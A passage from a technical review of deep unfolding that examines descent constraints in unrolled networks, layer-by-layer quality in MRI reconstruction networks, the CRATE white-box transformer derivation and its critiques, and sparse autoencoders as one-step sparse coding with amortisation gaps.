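Their results suggest that the constraint reduces accuracy only slightly. On 20 blurred photographs of faces, at four combinations of blur and noise, the learned proximal network scored within 0.2 decibels of the best method tested and 0.4 to 0.8 above DnCNN, an ordinary denoising network. The best method was also designed to approximate a proximal operator, though, so the test did not include a state-of-the-art unconstrained denoiser. On X-ray tomography, the network scored 34.14 decibels, compared with 34.76 for a method trained for that scanner set-up. That is about 15 per cent more squared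 error, but some of the gap probably comes from the other method's scanner-specific training.

Fang and colleagues also proved that ADMM, a standard algorithm for such objectives, converges when it uses one of their networks as its proximal step. The limit is a critical point of the objective, which may not be its minimum. The proof requires mild conditions on the settings and applies to one network repeated until the estimate settles, so it doesn't show how good the estimate is after ten or fifteen layers.

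### Training the layers to descend

Even a network built from an algorithm with a well-defined objective may not lower that objective at each layer. Shlezinger and colleagues note that, under standard conditions, the classical iterations never increase a smooth convex objective. Training on the final output removes this guarantee, so Hadou and colleagues required each layer of their ten-layer LISTA to bring its estimate at least 5 per cent closer to the solution on average.

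During training, each of these conditions has its own weight in the loss, and that weight grows as long as the layer violates the condition. The conditions alone do not guarantee the gradual progress that the constrained network made. If the first nine layers only just met them, 63 per cent of the original distance would still be left for the tenth to remove.

The constraints also made the networks more robust. In a small least-squares example, Hadou and colleagues disturbed the estimate at the third step. Gradient descent and the constrained network both recovered, but the ordinary network finished farther from the solution than it had started. The constrained LISTA also handled noisy input images better than the ordinary one. The noise that constrained training adds between layers does not seem to explain this advantage, because training an ordinary LISTA with the same noise hardly made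 it more robust.

Hadou and colleagues' face-completion network has a learned proximal step. Each of its five layers takes a data-consistency step, converts the image into a code with an invertible neural network, shrinks the code towards zero and converts it back. Shorter codes are supposed to mean more probable images, so the code's length serves as the penalty term. Without constraints, this length rose and fell from layer to layer, but with them it fell steadily. The two networks' restored faces looked almost identical until the researchers added noise to the input, which distorted the unconstrained network's faces sooner and more severely. The falling code length is weaker evidence of descent than it seems, because each layer learns its own code, and the same length may imply a different probability in each.

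A later study from the same group, *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, applied descent constraints to problems with side conditions, such as sharing power in a wireless network. In its quadratic example, the layers' outputs moved towards the optimum with only mild oscillations, whereas without the descent constraints they wandered widely and missed it. The descent constraints therefore also improved the final answer in this example.

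These constraints hold only on average. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) reports that the loss fell on 70.8 per cent of individual steps in a constrained transformer. Hadou and colleagues describe an older alternative, safeguarding, which checks each layer's output while the network is in use and substitutes a classical iteration if the output fails a descent test. This protects every input, but a test based on the objective requires a computable penalty, which most denoising networks lack.

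### Layer-by-layer quality in MRI networks

Qi and colleagues measured image quality after each of the 12 layers of a trained E2E-VarNet and found that the PSNR fluctuated from layer to layer. Every odd-numbered layer produced a poor image, often missing the background or other coarse features, and the next layer repaired it. The PSNR fluctuated less in a version that used the same weights in all layers.

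A zigzag is not necessarily a fault. Chebyshev steps also increase some errors temporarily, and they beat a constant step. To find out whether E2E-VarNet needed its detours, Qi and colleagues trained it to avoid them. They fixed the step sizes in advance and gave each layer a target on the straight line between the starting image and the true one. By default, the first layer's target is 35 per cent of the way along and the sixth layer's is 97 per cent, which leaves the later layers only small corrections to make. The PSNR then rose steadily from layer to layer, and the final images improved too. On simulated brain scans at 8× acceleration, the results were:

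| Training | Final PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Final image only | 32.68 |
| Fixed step sizes | 33.06 |
| True image as every layer's target | 33.39 |
| Fixed step sizes and straight-line targets | 33.62 |

The detours were therefore unnecessary on these scans. On real single-coil knee scans, PSNR rose from 31.18 to 31.54, an increase that was not statistically significant, and a measure of structural similarity fell from 0.704 to 0.687.

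A rising PSNR means that the images are getting closer to the true one, but it does not establish that the layers are lowering ½‖Ax − y‖² + R(x), because nobody has shown that the trained Φ corresponds to any R. Qi and colleagues derive their method by treating the layers as steps of a flow that carries the starting image to the true one. They acknowledge that this correspondence is algebraic and does not hold probabilistically along the whole path.

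Mëhillaj and Konukoglu obtained less favourable results for intermediate targets. They compared three ways of training a 15-layer network at 8× acceleration:

| Training signal | Cleaner knee scans (decibels) | Brain scans (decibels) |
|---|---|---|
| Final image only | 29.90 | 34.38 |
| True image at every layer (GLEAM) | 29.33 | 32.11 |
| Straight-line targets only | 25.50 | 24.07 |

The network with straight-line targets barely learned anything on the brain scans. But Mëhillaj and Konukoglu left out the final-image loss that Qi and colleagues use alongside these targets, because it would have taken too much memory, which is also why GLEAM trains its layers separately. Their results are compatible with those of Qi and colleagues if intermediate targets help as a small addition to the final loss but work poorly in its place.

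Mëhillaj and Konukoglu's own method is trained on the final image alone and uses the same network in all 15 layers, with the layer number as an extra input. It scored 29.70 decibels on the knee scans with 8.1 million weights, while E2E-VarNet scored 29.90 with 116 million. A wider version of their method, with 73 million weights, scored 30.33. Reusing one network is closer to a classical algorithm and leaves a single learned step to inspect, although that step can still change from layer to layer because it takes the layer number as an input.

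### Whether better images are enough

A practitioner could reply that this matters little, because the purpose of a scan is an accurate image, training on the final image works well, and the one step that describes the scanner can still be interpreted. The knee test supports this, since the network worked well with a changed A without retraining. The layer doesn't guarantee that the image closely matches the recorded data, because Φ can also change the measured frequencies, but anyone can check the match by computing Ax − y for the finished image.

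This is a reasonable defence of the networks as tools, but it covers only the measured frequencies. If Φ adds a false detail that lies entirely in the unmeasured frequencies, Ax − y does not change. Only the learned step can make such a detail more or less likely, and an ordinary Φ has no penalty that a user could inspect. Average image quality is an imperfect substitute for that inspection. A diffusion-based method scored lower than E2E-VarNet on the cleaner scans but higher on knee scans whose reference images were noisy. Mëhillaj and Konukoglu attribute this to the noise, since an image scores higher if it reproduces the noise in the reference.

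The defence also does not justify stronger claims of interpretability. In *Physically Interpretable Multi-Degradation Image Restoration via Deep Unfolding and Explainable Convolution*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2025) concede that earlier unfolded networks leave their decisions "largely a 'black box'", and claim "strong physical interpretability" for their own. Their network removes rain, haze and noise from photographs, and uses two matrices meant to describe the damage. Other networks update these matrices, and others replace operations that the original algorithm would have computed explicitly. The training loss compares only the restored photograph with the clean one, so the matrices can remain in the formula without describing the actual rain or haze.

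## Transformers and sparse autoencoders read as unfolded algorithms

Most of today's language and vision models are transformers. A transformer splits a text or image into pieces called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention updates every token with a weighted average of the others, and a small network then processes each token separately. Engineers found this design largely by experiment. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) instead derived a similar layer by unfolding an optimisation algorithm. They describe the resulting network, CRATE, as "mathematically fully interpretable".

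### Sparse rate reduction

Let Z be a matrix whose N columns are the tokens, each with d entries. CRATE's objective, sparse rate reduction, is to make

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

as large as possible. The last term counts the nonzero entries. The first, the coding rate, estimates how many bits it takes to record the tokens to a precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d/(Nε²)) · ZᵀZ)

The determinant grows as the tokens point in more varied directions. For two tokens of length 1, with d/(Nε²) = 1, it is 3 if they point the same way and 4 if they are perpendicular.

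Rᶜ is the sum of the coding rates of the tokens' projections onto K subspaces, each with a few dimensions. The matrix Uₖ, learned in training, holds the directions of subspace k. The objective therefore favours tokens that have few nonzero entries and vary a lot overall but fit compactly into a few subspaces.

### From compression to attention

A CRATE layer starts with a gradient step that should lower Rᶜ. Let Gₖ = (UₖᵀZ)ᵀ(UₖᵀZ), a table of the similarities between tokens in subspace k, and let γ = p/(Nε²), where p is the number of dimensions in each subspace. The gradient is

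∇Rᶜ = γ Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ(I + γGₖ)⁻¹

Yu and colleagues turn this into attention with four simplifications:

1. They replace the inverse with I − γGₖ, which is accurate only when γGₖ is small.
2. They replace Gₖ with softmax(Gₖ), which converts each token's similarities into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. They assume that the subspaces together cover the tokens, so that Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ is roughly Z.
4. They drop a factor that shrinks Z.

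With step size κ, the first three give

(1 − κγ)Z + κγ² Σₖ UₖUₖᵀZ · softmax(Gₖ)

Dropping the factor 1 − κγ makes each token's new value its old value plus a weighted average of similar tokens, as in ordinary attention. CRATE uses Uₖ where a standard transformer uses three different matrices to compare and average the tokens.

The network that Yu and colleagues trained departs further from the derivation. To simplify the implementation, they replaced the matrices Uₖ, which map the averages back to full tokens, with a free trainable matrix W. Training could in principle make W the negative of what it replaced, which would reverse the step, so the formula no longer determines whether the layer compresses the tokens or spreads them out.

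### From sparse coding to the second half of the layer

The other half of the layer is one step of ISTA. Let Y be the output of the attention step and D a square trainable dictionary. The step looks for a sparse code Z with Y ≈ DZ. It allows only non-negative entries, so soft thresholding becomes the common network function ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero:

Z = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ)

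If D is orthogonal, replacing Y with its code does not change R, so this step can ignore R. Yu and colleagues concede that the choice is not rigorously justified, although they derive a similar step for mutually perpendicular tokens of equal length. Their published pseudocode does not force D to stay orthogonal.

The step is also small. With an orthogonal D and the default η of 0.1, the layer outputs ReLU(0.9Y + 0.1(DᵀY − λ)), whereas the full sparse code is ReLU(DᵀY − λ). Each layer learns its own Uₖ and D, so successive layers are steps on different objectives.

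### Whether the layers optimise the objective

Yu and colleagues measured Rᶜ and the share of nonzero entries after each layer, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet samples. In trained networks, both measures usually fell from one layer to the next, though the last layer was less sparse. Untrained networks did much worse. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents CRATE in this way and reports that every layer consistently lowers both measures.

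These measurements leave out R, the term that should stay large. Shrinking every token lowers both Rᶜ and R, so a falling Rᶜ does not show that the whole objective is improving.

Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found a more basic problem. When they stacked 12 of the simplified attention steps, without the sparse coding steps, and applied them to random tokens, Rᶜ rose at every layer. A single token with one entry shows why. Let z = 1 and γ = κ = 1, so that Rᶜ = ½ log(1 + z²) = 0.35. An exact gradient step moves z to 0.5 and lowers Rᶜ to 0.11. The derivation of the simplified step dropped the part of the gradient that would have shrunk the token, so the step adds the token to itself, which gives z = 2 and raises Rᶜ to 0.80.

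The complete network did better. Hu and colleagues computed the full objective, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. In the untrained network, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. They suspect that the ReLU in the sparse coding step helps compress the tokens. A full CRATE layer also rescales the tokens before each step, which may contribute.

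Training then made the objective worse at nearly every layer, whereas Yu and colleagues found that it improved the two terms they measured. The data sets and measures differ, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Hu and colleagues think the untrained layers compress too much and training restores information needed for classification. If so, the architecture favours the objective to some extent, but the trained parameters do not optimise it.

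They also compared four versions of the attention step:

| Version | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As derived, with Uₖ throughout | 76.9% | 43.4% |
| Sign reversed, so that it lowers Rᶜ | 81.5% | 55.1% |
| Output matrix transposed | 85.5% | 60.6% |
| Free output matrix W (standard CRATE) | 86.7% | 62.4% |

Reversing the sign brought the step closer to its stated purpose and improved accuracy, which is some evidence for the objective. But transposing the output matrix, which the derivation does not justify, improved accuracy more, and the free matrix improved it most.

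The objective may still be useful as a diagnostic. Among trained CRATE variants of the same width, better values of the objective were associated with smaller gaps between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445, the highest of the measures Hu and colleagues tried. Adding the objective to the training loss raised accuracy by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points, with the largest gains in the weakest version.

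### Accuracy and segmentation

On ImageNet, a CRATE with 22.8 million parameters classified 70.8 per cent of images correctly, compared with 72.4 per cent for a standard vision transformer (ViT) with 22.1 million. Yu and colleagues reasonably call these results similar. The comparison is less favourable to CRATE at other sizes. Their largest CRATE, with 77.6 million parameters, scored 71.3 per cent, while a ViT with 5.7 million scored 71.5 per cent.

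The best evidence that CRATE's internals are easier to interpret comes from its attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights each part of an image. In *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023), Yu, Chu and colleagues trained CRATE only to classify images, yet its maps often outlined the main object. They scored the maps by overlap with the true outlines, where 100 is a perfect match. Two sizes of CRATE scored 23.9 and 23.6, while ViTs trained the same way scored 14.1 and 19.2. ViTs trained with DINO, a more elaborate method that needs no labels, scored about 27. A longer account of CRATE, also titled *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023), claims that its internal representations are much more interpretable than those of black-box transformers.

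Yu, Chu and colleagues attribute the outlines to CRATE using one matrix where ViT uses three. This explanation does not require the layers to lower the coding rate Rᶜ, because with a single matrix the attention between two patches depends directly on how similar they are. That would tend to group the patches of one object even if the layers increased Rᶜ.

### Sparse autoencoders as one step of sparse coding

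Researchers also use sparse coding to study transformers that they did not design this way. They record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and try to write each activation vector x as a combination of a few patterns, called features, from a large dictionary D. They hope that each feature represents a recognisable concept. A dictionary can hold many more features than x has entries, because only a few are active at once.

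A sparse autoencoder learns the dictionary and a fast way of computing the code z. Apart from a constant offset, it is

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Training makes x̂ close to x while keeping z sparse. The encoder has the same form as the first step of ISTA. Starting from zero, with non-negative codes, that step gives z = ReLU(μDᵀx − μρ), which is the encoder with W = μDᵀ and b = −μρ. Training leaves W and b free, as in LISTA, but the network stops after one layer, so it never computes the residual x − Dz, the part of x that the code doesn't reconstruct.

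### The amortisation gap

A sparse coding algorithm solves a new optimisation problem for each input. An autoencoder amortises this work by learning one encoder for all inputs, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every activation.

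O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-step encoder cannot do this when there are more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together. When a feature occurs alone, the encoder's linear part must not give any other feature a positive signal. When two features occur together, their signals add, so a negative signal from one would reduce the measured strength of the other. Therefore, all signals between different features must be zero, which is impossible with fewer dimensions than features.

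Three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show the effect. With W = Dᵀ and no threshold, the first feature alone gives signals of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU recovers the correct code (1, 0, 0). The first two features together give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the encoder finds the right features but at half their strength. Doubling W would correct the pair but make single features twice as strong as they should be. Repeating the ISTA step solves both cases, because the pair's strengths rise from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875 and approach 1, while a single feature stays at 1.

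The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. O'Neill and colleagues note that it is consistent with earlier proofs that one-step encoders usually succeed on random codes if their weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem does not apply to unfolded encoders with several steps.

They measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, iterative sparse coding produced codes whose correlation with the true codes was more than 10 per cent higher than the autoencoder's.

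### Unfolding several steps of matching pursuit

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) unfolded matching pursuit, a classical greedy algorithm, into an encoder with several steps. Each step finds the dictionary column that best matches the unexplained part of x, adds it to the code and subtracts its contribution. The encoder has no weights apart from the dictionary, and an extra step never increases the reconstruction error.

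The subtraction matters most for features that overlap. Take h₁ = (1, 0), h₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and x = h₁ + 0.5h₂, so the true strengths are 1 and 0.5. Multiplying x by Dᵀ once gives strengths of 1.4 and 1.3, which counts the overlap twice. Matching pursuit gives h₁ a strength of 1.4, subtracts 1.4h₁ from x and then gives h₂ a strength of 0.18. This avoids the double counting but assigns nearly all of the overlap to h₁, so taking more steps doesn't guarantee the right code when the algorithm is greedy.

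A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), tested the method on 20 artificial features arranged as parents and children. Two standard autoencoders merged child features with their parents, and a third, designed for hierarchies, distorted the relations between siblings. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of structure unless siblings overlapped strongly. On activations from four vision models, it reconstructed more of the variance with the same number of active features. On CLIP, a model of images and captions, matching pursuit found more features that responded to both images and captions, while standard autoencoders mostly learned separate features for each.

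The paper does not present the method as generally superior. Matching pursuit suits features with this hierarchical structure and may work poorly on others.

### What follows for the features

A smaller amortisation gap does not necessarily make features easier to interpret. O'Neill and colleagues trained three encoders on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, each with a dictionary of 16,896 features. GPT-4o wrote a description of each sampled feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second copy used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The median scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

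| Encoder | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step (sparse autoencoder) | about 0.6 |
| Iterative sparse coding, 100 steps | about 0.6 |
| Ordinary network with one hidden layer | 0.83 |

Iterative sparse coding was no better than the autoencoder, and the best encoder was an ordinary network rather than an unfolded algorithm. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that they tuned the iterative method poorly, and they do not explain why the ordinary network did better. The result still weakens the common assumption that only simple encoders find interpretable features.

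Another argument for simple encoders is that a powerful one may find features that the language model does not use. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because the activations are the product of many layers of computation. But their scores do not show whether the model uses the features an encoder finds. An encoder that needs 100 steps to detect a feature may extract something that the model's next layer cannot detect.

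The choice of encoder also affects which features an autoencoder learns. On handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that a standard ReLU autoencoder mostly learned whole digits, while several other designs learned pen strokes. The matching pursuit autoencoder learned both, usually selecting whole digits first and strokes later. Matching pursuit is a greedy algorithm that takes the largest component first by design, so this order is only weak evidence that the data have the same hierarchy.

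Unlike a resistance or a viscosity, a feature in a language model has no independently known value, so researchers cannot check a learned dictionary against the true one. They can test a feature by changing the activations along it and seeing whether the model's output changes as the feature's description predicts. Neither a low reconstruction error nor a small amortisation gap can replace that test.
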